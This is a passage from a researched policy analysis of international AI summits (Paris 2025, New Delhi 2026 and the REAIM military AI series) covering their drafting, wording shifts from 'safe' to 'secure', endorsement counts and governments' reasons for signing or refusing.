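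Safety and security occupy little of the text. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version that EU governments received three days before the summit. It uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" twice, both times at the end of a string of adjectives, and never uses the noun "security". Only the fifth of its six paragraphs is devoted to safety, and the final version kept that paragraph essentially unchanged. In it, governments say that the economic benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only use of the word "risks" in the document.

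CSIS slightly overstated the change when it concluded that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. The statement still has a paragraph on safety, though it is mostly about past work. The statement does not mention the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by then, and it does not oblige governments to act on dangerous models.

### Who was consulted, and what changed

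France consulted more widely than Britain had, and earlier. According to the presidency, a steering committee met five times, bringing together representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions, academics, companies and civil society. It guided five contact groups, one for each theme, which were the main channel for experts. More than 700 people joined these groups from the summer of 2024. (The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives the figure as more than 800.) More than 500 civil society organisations took part in another five meetings.

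The general public had a separate citizens' consultation, run by the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, the French National Digital Council, a non-profit called The Future Society and a research hub at Sciences Po. It attracted "several thousand contributions". In its account of the preparations, the presidency cited this total as evidence of openness but did not include the questions asked or the most common answers. The statement does not mention the consultation, and the number of replies does not show how much influence, if any, they had.

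The expert groups probably had more effect. The presidency made them responsible for "jointly building the Summit's outcomes", and the energy and employment observatories match the themes they worked on. They also started about six months before the first known drafts, whereas Britain held its workshops after publishing its objectives. But the organisers had built the groups around the five themes, so participants could argue for stronger work on misuse within the trust theme much more easily than they could argue that safety deserved more than a fifth of the summit.

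The clearest record of consultation changing the text is from talks with governments. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, showed drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. By 4 February it had a version "revised to reflect the feedback received from the delegations", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025).

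### How many governments endorsed it

Reports on the day, including The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), gave 58 countries as signatories. French officials expected others to join in the following hours, and some did. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts 62 states plus the African Union and the EU, matching the 64 signatories in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

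CSIS compares Paris with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, counting only the leaders' declaration for Seoul. The Paris text had more than twice as many signatories as any earlier summit text, even counting the longer ministers' list from Seoul. China, which was on neither Seoul list, endorsed the Paris text. Australia joined "over 90 other countries" in Paris, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Although the text committed them to very little, roughly a third of the governments present did not sign it.

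### The American refusal

US vice-president JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He spoke instead about "AI opportunity" and made four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the United States would be the partner of choice; excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and AI should create jobs for American workers.

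Much of the speech was about European law. Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help established companies. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and about what its privacy law, the GDPR, costs small firms. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also said, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

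Vance also spoke of trust, but he meant trust between countries, not the trust of users that safety and security earn in the French programme. He said that partnership with the United States required such trust, and that creating it required international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. On this view, countries earn the trust of a partner government and its industry by regulating lightly.

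Vance's speech explains American policy clearly, but it doesn't explain the refusal to sign well, because the statement contains no regulation or other obligations for companies. It even includes a promise to help innovation "thrive". Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the US government gave no immediate reason for not signing. CSIS heard that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Those themes do appear throughout the text, so the reported objections fit it better than Vance's arguments do.

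*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a story in The Times that the United States had ruled out beforehand any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the hosts met only one of the three conditions, since the statement covers both the environment and the UN. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the Bletchley Declaration, so the omission need not have been a concession to Washington.

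### The British refusal

A British government spokesperson explained the refusal to the Financial Times, saying that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to HRD, the government agreed with much of the text and signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the UK would only join initiatives in its national interest.

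The drafting history gives some support to the complaint about governance. The 7 February text still contained the sentence "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". A map of which body does what would have given Britain at least a little of the clarity it wanted. In the final version, governments only took note of discussions in other international forums.

The British complaint about national security was accurate, since the Paris statement avoids the subject, but it was awkward because Britain's own Bletchley Declaration had avoided it too. The Bletchley Declaration did name dangers that worry security officials, and the Paris statement names none of them. Britain's government had also changed since Bletchley, and its interest in national security was more than an excuse for refusing to sign, since three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI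 Security Institute.

Many observers suspected another motive. Bruun and colleagues record two interpretations, that Britain disapproved of the summit's change of theme and that it was adjusting to the new administration in Washington. According to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, British minister Alex Norris denied on television that Britain had refused in order to side with the United States. The two governments refused on the same day, but that is weak evidence of a common motive because both faced the same summit deadline.

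### Could one text have satisfied both?

Britain and the United States objected to the text on global governance for opposing reasons. Britain wanted more practical detail about who would govern AI and how, while the United States, if the reports are right, thought the text was already too multilateral. A paragraph assigning tasks to UN bodies might have answered Britain's objection but would certainly have aggravated the American one. "Practical clarity" could also mean a short list of tasks for a few capable governments, which Washington might have accepted more easily than another UN process.

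National security offers more common ground. Vance listed it among the uses of AI his government wanted to advance and warned other countries against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*, Fox News). Before the summit, Dennis and colleagues predicted that making security a core item would probably be vital to keeping the United States involved. Both governments had also endorsed the 2023 agreement on testing models for national security risks.

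The United States and the United Kingdom could both have accepted a short text that focused on the security risks of advanced models and left out diversity, climate and the UN. It would have resembled the 2023 testing agreement, which did not include China. But France and India could hardly have presented such a text as the result of a summit on inclusive and sustainable AI, and they would probably have lost China's endorsement if it mentioned adversaries. They would also have had to give up most of the agenda that attracted the other 62 countries. The United States did not object to summit declarations in general, since it endorsed the one in New Delhi a year later.

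### A separate event and a separate text on weapons

France discussed military AI separately from the main summit, at "Military Talks" that the French Ministry of the Armed Forces held at the École Militaire on the afternoon of 10 February. The ministry's press invitation, *AI Action Summit*, describes an audience of military delegations, manufacturers, diplomats and researchers. The programme covered the use of AI on the battlefield, models that need little computing power or energy, and the risks of military AI amid geopolitical competition. French arms companies and start-ups had booths beside the lecture halls. Sébastien Lecornu, then minister for the armed forces, was due to open the event, according to the ministry's *Summit for Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

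The *Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems* followed the next day. France's later submission to the UN secretary-general, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, summarises the declaration's main commitment, which is that governments will not let an autonomous weapon system take a life-and-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Because of the word "completely", a weapon that picks its own targets after a commander has approved the area and time of an attack might well be acceptable, and a government could endorse the promise without cancelling any programme it had under way.

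Support was much narrower than for the main statement, with 28 countries according to France's submission. Sofia Romansky, an analyst who spoke at the Military Talks, gave an earlier figure of 26, "primarily European", in *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by HCSS, a research centre in The Hague. She thought the summit had broken with its predecessors by addressing military AI directly.

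The main statement stayed with that practice. A footnote in the draft of 7 February limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with "the approach of previous Summits", which is the official reason for leaving weapons out. There seems to have been a practical reason too, because fewer than half as many governments accepted the weapons declaration, and a combined text would have risked losing the rest. India's position may also have played a part. Bruun and colleagues report that India was among the states with reservations about a proposed formula on human control during talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2025. As co-chair, India therefore had a reason to prefer two documents, though there is no evidence that it asked for them.

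The French submission also uses the civilian summit's vocabulary: military AI should be responsible, "sûre, sécurisée et digne de confiance" (safe, secure and trustworthy). For the armed forces, these words have a more technical meaning. A system is trustworthy if engineers have tested and qualified it for a defined use, with a rigour that matches how critical its function is. Security means protecting its data from theft and deliberate contamination, which is the older sense of "AI security". These conditions for trustworthy AI are more precise than anything in the statement that 62 countries endorsed.

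### Was risk sidelined?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had expected better, wrote that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Researchers and companies presented their work on emerging security threats at hastily organised events in hotels around Paris. A speaker in the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the Bletchley summit, had come out about a week earlier and was discussed in a back room. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, was not invited to present it in the official programme, as Bruun and colleagues note, although he spoke at many side events.

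The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, expected work on safety to continue but thought competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide, with new leaders in Washington and Brussels and a Chinese government intent on growth. If he is right, another host with a narrower agenda might not have done much better in February 2025.

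According to Bruun and colleagues, people who had long criticised the focus on advanced AI welcomed the change as a chance to discuss large models' energy use, biases and poor performance outside the English-speaking world. In 2023, more than 100 organisations had accused the British government of neglecting similar concerns. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the Paris summit, found its discussion of current harms "notably muted" too. The summit's statement partly supports his view. It discusses energy and jobs at some length, but does not mention bias or discrimination, which the press kit had listed under trust.

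The hosts defended the wide agenda by arguing that AI affects work, culture, language and politics, so decisions about it need open processes with many kinds of participant if they are to be "informed and legitimate". The long list of endorsers supports their argument. Dennis and colleagues also saw an advantage in including emerging AI powers such as India in the talks, but warned that a broad scope could dilute the work on safety.

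It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the wider agenda. India and China had both endorsed the narrow Bletchley Declaration, so neither needed a summit on jobs and energy to take part. Britain had also deliberately invited few governments, while France invited about 90, and a longer guest list would have produced more signatures on almost any mild text. The wider agenda probably gave governments without frontier developers a better reason to send a president or prime minister, and it made India a natural choice as co-chair and next host. France gained signatories but lost the endorsement of the two governments that, in Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement, had the strongest technical expertise on the security of advanced AI.

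He concluded that the next summit should not try to recover Bletchley's aims. Combining extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would blur all three, so he proposed separate talks on safety and security among the countries that lead in AI, with states such as Singapore acting as go-betweens. A month earlier, Dennis and colleagues had instead recommended that the summits themselves specialise in the trust and safety of advanced AI, because no other international forum did so. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits at all.

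## New Delhi 2026: from "safe and trusted" to "secure and trusted"

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first held in a developing country. It named the event the AI Impact Summit and divided the work into seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, with a working group for each. One group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the summit declaration's paragraph on the same theme is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Ninety countries have endorsed the declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which both refused to sign in Paris.

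### A text without "safe", "safety" or "risk"

The final declaration, published online by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk", "harm", "threat" or "misuse". The closest it comes to a warning is a line about AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's.

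Some journalists added the missing word "safe", or "safety", in their reports on the declaration. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), which drew on a copy of the draft, described one of the declaration's aims as making AI "safe and trustworthy". MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, interpreted the declaration as a sign of a global shift toward "voluntary safety measures". Most readers probably take "secure" to mean much the same as "safe".

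Singh and colleagues argue that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include the security implications of AI. Under the UK government's 2023 definitions, the change narrowed the focus, because "security" was a much narrower term than "safety". The Carnegie reading depends on the wider sense of "security" that Britain adopted in 2025, which very little in the declaration supports.

People at the summit, including the Indian hosts, still talked about safety. Yoshua Bengio, whom the French organisers had left out of their official programme, presented the new International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "mitigating risks" and of putting "human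 safety and dignity at the heart of AI", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

### The security paragraph, clause by clause

In the first of the paragraph's three sentences, governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The UN's 2024 formula, which the Paris statement repeated, was "safe, secure and trustworthy". New Delhi's version drops "safe" and adds "robust", an engineering term for a system that keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions. The purpose, close to the French one, is for people to be able to trust AI so that they will use it and the economy will benefit.

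The second sentence begins with the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The governments do not say what these are aspects of, and "potential" leaves open whether there are any. The phrase could cover model theft, chemical weapons and cyberattacks by a hostile army. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, quotes the governments as saying that the aspects themselves "remain important", which is a stronger claim than the original, where only deepening the understanding of them is called important.

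Governments then "recognize the importance of" four things. The most specific is "security in AI systems", which fits the older, narrower sense of AI security that excludes attacks like the one on the hospital.

The next phrase, "industry-led voluntary measures", is the only one in the paragraph that gives a particular group the lead. At Bletchley, governments had told developers that they bore a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of measures that companies choose to take, which could include a published safety framework or a content filter.

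The text does not specify who should carry out the "adoption of technical solutions". The last item covers law, as "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Every government can find its own policy in this wording, since each decides for itself what is "appropriate". The EU can read it as describing its AI Act, and the United States as supporting light rules sector by sector.

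The paragraph commits no one to any of this, because its strongest verb is "recognize". It also does not call for testing before release, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities or give a role to the institutes that governments had set up after Bletchley.

### The Trusted AI Commons

In the third sentence, governments "recognize the development of" the paragraph's only concrete product, the Trusted AI Commons, a shared online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, together with "its voluntary guidance note". They only "take note" of most of the summit's other products. "Recognize" is only slightly more supportive, since recognising a product's development is not the same as agreeing to use or pay for it.

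CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a policy research centre in Kochi, describes how the Commons is supposed to work. Contributors will provide tests, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Any country may take what it needs and adapt it to its own rules. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and nothing is binding. The intended users are mainly governments that cannot afford to build such tools. Without the Commons, an official in Tanzania who wants to check whether a system is fair before buying it would have to start from scratch or rely on the seller.

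Twenty-two countries and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, had endorsed the Commons by the end of the summit month. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, but not the United States. Nigeria does not appear among the endorsers of the declaration, so a government could evidently want the Commons' tools without endorsing the declaration. The UK's endorsement is a little surprising, because it had told its own institute a year earlier not to focus on bias, and the Commons is meant to include methods for reducing bias.

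IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the government's official list, includes a "Guidance Note on AI Governance" next to the framework for the Commons. This is presumably the guidance note that the declaration refers to. The list also includes a document on "AI and Child Safety", one of the few official products that still has "safety" in its title.

CPPR calls the contents of the Commons "technical AI safety resources", and the project's original name seems to have included "safety". According to Singh and colleagues, the working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI in the Global South. The description suggests that this is the same project. If so, the tools remained but "safety" was dropped from the name.

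### When the wording changed, and at whose request

The security wording was in place before the leaders met in New Delhi. The draft that the Council of the European Union sent to national officials on 10 February already had the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", and its security paragraph is identical to the final one. Edits elsewhere in the text corrected "complimentarily" and "work to fostering", changed one spelling to British, and removed a blank space for the number of participating countries.

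The change from "safe" to "secure" must have come before 10 February. The draft was already a revised version, but no earlier one has surfaced. No news outlet or government has said when the word changed, who asked for it, or why.

There is some circumstantial evidence, because "inclusion", like "safe", disappeared between the working groups and the declaration. A Carnegie Endowment report on a pre-summit event lists a working group on "inclusion for social empowerment", and the matching heading in the declaration is "Access for Social Empowerment". The other five groups' names barely changed. Neither "inclusion" nor "inclusive" appears in the declaration, although one of the summit's products is an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI. Judging by the Paris summit, the US government disliked both "safe" and "inclusion".

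This makes American influence the most likely explanation, but it does not show that any American official asked for the change. India wanted as many endorsements as possible and could have removed the words in advance. The US administration has also used the word "safe" itself. Brookings quotes its April 2025 instructions to federal agencies, which prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Other governments may have had their own reasons for preferring a milder text.

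India's other documents make it less likely that "secure" was purely India's preference. In July 2024, ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, met in New Delhi. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" and acknowledged risks related to safety, security and malicious use. A briefing for the 2026 summit from the government's Press Information Bureau lists an AI Safety Institute among India's new institutions. Singh and colleagues, who are close to the Indian debate, write that India stayed committed to AI safety "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". This suggests that India gave up the word "safe" with little resistance, but they do not say whether anyone opposed it.

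### How the United States could endorse it

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation and spoke on 20 February. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He complained that international forums such as the UN's new dialogue on AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. He also said a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protected established companies and cut developing countries off from the AI economy. The United States was on the list of endorsers the next day.

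The two positions are compatible because the declaration imposes no rules and sets up no authority. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, and it does not mention the United Nations. In the preamble, governments promise to build shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". The United States could endorse the text without having to join any of the projects in it, and it stayed out of the Trusted AI Commons.

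The declaration also avoids most of what reportedly put American officials off in Paris. It does not use the words "diversity" or "climate", and it treats energy as a matter of efficiency, which exporters of data centres would have no reason to oppose. In his speech, Kratsios dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

Much of what remained suited American trade policy. Governments praised the "wide-scale adoption" of AI, and Kratsios was there to promote American technology for it. He announced a corps of technical volunteers, a programme to combine partner countries' own AI companies with American chips and models, and new finance for developing countries that import them. He said "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best available technology instead of trying to build everything at home. He also promoted American suppliers on security, saying they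 would keep "backdoor risk" low and sensitive data inside the buyers' own borders.

In Paris, Vance had spoken of trust between partner countries, whereas Kratsios spoke of the public's trust. He named the public's lack of trust and uncertainty about regulation as the two main limits on the use of AI in the United States. He said that earning this trust required policy frameworks, regulatory or not, that "safeguard the public interest". This is close to the declaration's line about frameworks that promote the public interest. The similarity suggests that he had little difficulty with that line, but it is weak evidence that Americans wrote it, since the phrase is common and he spoke ten days after the draft circulated.

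Brookings suggests that the US endorsement shows some openness to voluntary cooperation, even as the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the declaration requires so little that endorsing it is weak evidence of such openness. By contrast, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as reaffirming its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios had rejected.

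The United States got its firmer language elsewhere. On the day of Kratsios's speech, it published a joint declaration with India promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries seeking to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) notes that the group's founding text warns of "coercive dependencies" and that China is the clear target, though unnamed. At Bletchley, too, a smaller group without China had agreed the text on national security.

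Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its objections to the Paris statement, because the New Delhi text is weaker on governance and does not mention national security. Either those objections no longer mattered to Britain a year later, or they were never its only reason for not signing in Paris. The change fits the suspicion that Britain was following Washington in 2025, but Britain may instead have decided that a text this mild was not worth a quarrel with India.

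### Counting the endorsers

The declaration was due on Friday, 20 February, but India delayed it by a day. Vaishnaw said that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he told reporters. More signatories joined after publication.

| Date in 2026 | Names on the list | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 88 | 86 countries and two international organisations |
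| By 23 February | 89 | Bangladesh joins |
| 24 February | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala join |
| Later | 92 | Colombia joins |

The figure of 88 comes from the day the text appeared, when TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) separated the countries from the organisations. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. India's technology ministry then announced 89 endorsers, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The copy published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists the endorsers at that stage, including Bangladesh but not the three Latin American countries that came later.

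Several published totals count organisations as countries. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) includes two organisations in its 91 "Nations". Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and the agricultural fund, which counts those two organisations twice. The foreign ministry's list has 90 countries.

It includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China, although China was "all but absent" from the event, according to TIME's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Governments that regard each other as security threats could agree on the importance of "security" only if nobody specified whose security they meant.

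### Working groups, convenings and panels

India chaired all seven working groups, each with co-chairs from other countries. The groups clearly affected the declaration. Each of its seven thematic paragraphs ends with a product, such as the Commons, a charter or a set of guiding principles, and most of these came from the group on that theme. Governments could therefore use the groups to get a particular tool or playbook mentioned, but they had less influence over the headings, as the groups on safety and inclusion found.

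The widest consultation on record outside government came from the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Mago and Tewari, who wrote up the results, describe pre-summit meetings on four continents with people from government, civil society, universities, foundations, international organisations and industry. The meetings produced recommendations on five of the summit's themes and on two subjects that were not summit themes: participation by a range of stakeholders, and leadership and resources for the Global South.

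One of the five themes was "Safe and Trusted AI". Participants therefore gave their views on safety, and the declaration dealt with those views under the heading of security. The declaration mentions "multistakeholder" engagement twice, which matches one of their concerns, but the word is so common in international texts that it is poor evidence of their influence. The Global Network Initiative held another event in Delhi on 17 February, with on-the-record sessions on AI governance. European officials had already had the text for a week by then, and nothing of substance changed afterwards.

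In January, before the summit, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the AI Now Institute, described each summit as a struggle between the ambitions of its host and those of the AI industry, in which the original vision of safety had "diluted over time". After the summit, CPPR took up a complaint from the website TechPolicy.Press that heads of state and technology executives had met at a Leaders' Plenary and a CEO Roundtable to set the agenda and make decisions, while civil society, trade unions and human rights defenders had no forum of the same rank. CPPR wanted these groups to help shape the agenda and the results, "beyond mere participation".

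The critics have a fair case about the drafting of the declaration. No public record shows who outside government saw the draft, and the finished text refers to industry's voluntary measures but does not mention civil society. The organisers could reply that no earlier summit had let in so many people, but attending did not give visitors a say in the text. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000 and Brookings at 300,000. S. Krishnan, a senior official in the technology ministry, called the open doors a deliberate effort to democratise the event. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune (2026) that behind the photo opportunities he had seen "real hunger" for open-source AI suited to local cultures.

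They also objected to the substance of the summit. According to Open Future, Amnesty International criticised it for producing no enforceable measures against biometric surveillance, predictive policing or opaque decisions by public authorities. People already suffer these harms, which are the kind campaigners accused Britain of neglecting in 2023. The New Delhi summit might have taken them up, since it had moved away from catastrophic risk and presented itself as a voice for the Global South, but its declaration covers access to AI at length and does not cover protection from it. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) noted criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

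### Usage data and languages: the companies' commitments

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government drew up and Vaishnaw announced on 19 February. *The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

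The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to help build datasets and tests that show how well AI works in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

The New Delhi commitments contain nothing like the thresholds for severe risk that companies promised at Seoul. Perrigo found "no overt mention" in them of the earlier summits' work on AI risks. A company can keep both New Delhi promises without assessing whether its model is dangerous, although the Seoul promises remain in place and the new ones do not contradict them.

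Open Future objects that the promise on usage data treats the spread of AI as a natural event to be measured afterwards, when governments should first decide whether and where they want it. This is a fair criticism of the commitment, though governments making that decision would surely want the data too. Open Future prefers the promise on languages, which it says addresses "a concrete and identifiable challenge". That promise could also improve safety, because if a model's safeguards work in English but fail in Tamil, only a test in Tamil will show it. However, the commitment does not require companies to test safeguards, and most will probably start by testing accuracy.

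### Defence

Defence ministries played no visible part. None of the seven working groups dealt with military AI, and the declaration does not mention armed forces, even to exclude them as a footnote in the Paris draft had done. The organisers may have thought this exclusion too obvious to state, given themes such as skills, science and social empowerment.

The lists of participants support the same conclusion. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) names the leading members of the American delegation, who came from the science office, the State Department, the Commerce Department and the embassy. In Brussels, the Council sent the draft to its working party on telecommunications and filed it under telecoms and cyber matters. The closest thing to a defence contribution is IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*,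 a paper from a defence studies institute in New Delhi. However, it discusses civilian initiatives such as the G7's Hiroshima Process and UNESCO's work on AI ethics, and it is not a ministry's comment on a draft.

A defence ministry could still have privately advised its own government, for instance on the phrase "potential security aspects". It would have had little reason to press for more, because India and the EU had a separate Security and Defence Partnership, and governments that wanted to discuss military AI had their own summit series.

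## The REAIM summits: responsible use of AI by armed forces

The summit series on military AI began before the civilian one. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, more than eight months before Bletchley, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Each summit produced a non-binding text. The third text is the most practical and has the fewest endorsements.

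### Why military AI got its own series

At the start of 2023, governments discussed civilian AI in bodies such as the OECD. They discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, in UN talks in Geneva. Much of what armies wanted from AI fitted neither forum, because a program that sifts drone footage, suggests targets to a commander or plans supply convoys is neither a civilian tool nor necessarily an autonomous weapon. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a commission that the Dutch government launched at the first summit, identifies this as the gap left by earlier initiatives.

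The two Dutch ministers who hosted the summit gave different reasons for it. In the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023*, Wopke Hoekstra, then foreign minister, presented AI as a challenge for "international security and arms control". Kajsa Ollongren, then defence minister, called AI "of crucial importance to the armed forces of the future" in a statement that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published at the close. She expected AI to enable faster and better-informed decisions, which would protect Dutch troops and limit casualties. All three REAIM texts are written to serve both Hoekstra's aim of agreements between states and Ollongren's aim of better armed forces.

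The series also suited middle powers, and *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) describes it as "led and sustained" by them. The hosts of the Seoul summit wanted continuing talks that no single party would dominate, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

### What "responsible" means

"Responsible" describes the conduct of the people who design a weapon, buy it and give the orders, whereas "safe" and "trustworthy" describe the weapon itself. "Safe" is also an awkward word for something meant to cause harm. A guided missile that works exactly as intended would still fail most civilian definitions of AI safety. "Trustworthy" fits better, and France's armed forces use it for a system that engineers have tested for a defined task.

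REAIM governments judge the military use of AI by two standards. The first is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. The second is that a human must answer for each decision. A commander can use even a mediocre targeting system responsibly by knowing its limits and checking its suggestions, but aiming a perfectly reliable one at a hospital would be irresponsible.

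The REAIM summits cover military uses of AI that were outside the Bletchley summit's subject, such as an army's cyber unit using a model to shut down a hospital. The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action, agreed in Seoul, lists cyber operations among the uses of AI that deserve particular attention. Hospitals have special protection under humanitarian law, so the unit would probably be acting unlawfully however safe the model was.

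When governments call for "responsible" use, they also assume that AI has military benefits. In the REAIM (2023) Call to Action, they recognised that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", and that adopting it too early without enough testing is also dangerous. In Seoul they added that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. The REAIM Pathways to Action, agreed in A Coruña, begins with the declaration that the responsible use of military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security".

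That sentence is hard to dispute, because few people would call a use of AI responsible if it undermined peace. In the next sentence, which is more open to challenge, governments say that military AI, appropriately applied, can improve the protection of civilians and help armed forces comply with the law. GC REAIM had reported five months earlier that there was "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, and had found repeated failures to meet legal obligations in practice. The commission saw more promise in other tasks, such as locating civilians and delivering aid. Its findings do not refute the governments' claim, which is only about what AI can do, but they do not appear in the Pathways.

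Governments disagree about what "responsible" requires. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a "fundamental misalignment". Some states think international talks should not encourage lethal force at all and should focus on preventing AI from making weapons deadlier. Others think a responsible government has a duty to adopt AI, within the law, because of how wars are now fought. Governments in both camps can endorse a text on responsible AI as long as it leaves the meaning of "responsible" open, much as rivals could all endorse "security" in New Delhi.

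### The three texts compared

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human oversight, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacity | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
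| Testing | Warning against adoption without sufficient testing | Further discussion of testing protocols | Testing as part of doctrine and procurement, tied to defined uses |
| Legal review | Nothing | Encouragement to develop review procedures | Call to conduct reviews |
| Accountability | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Responsibility can never pass to machines | Audit trails, incident reports, clear chains of command, investigations |
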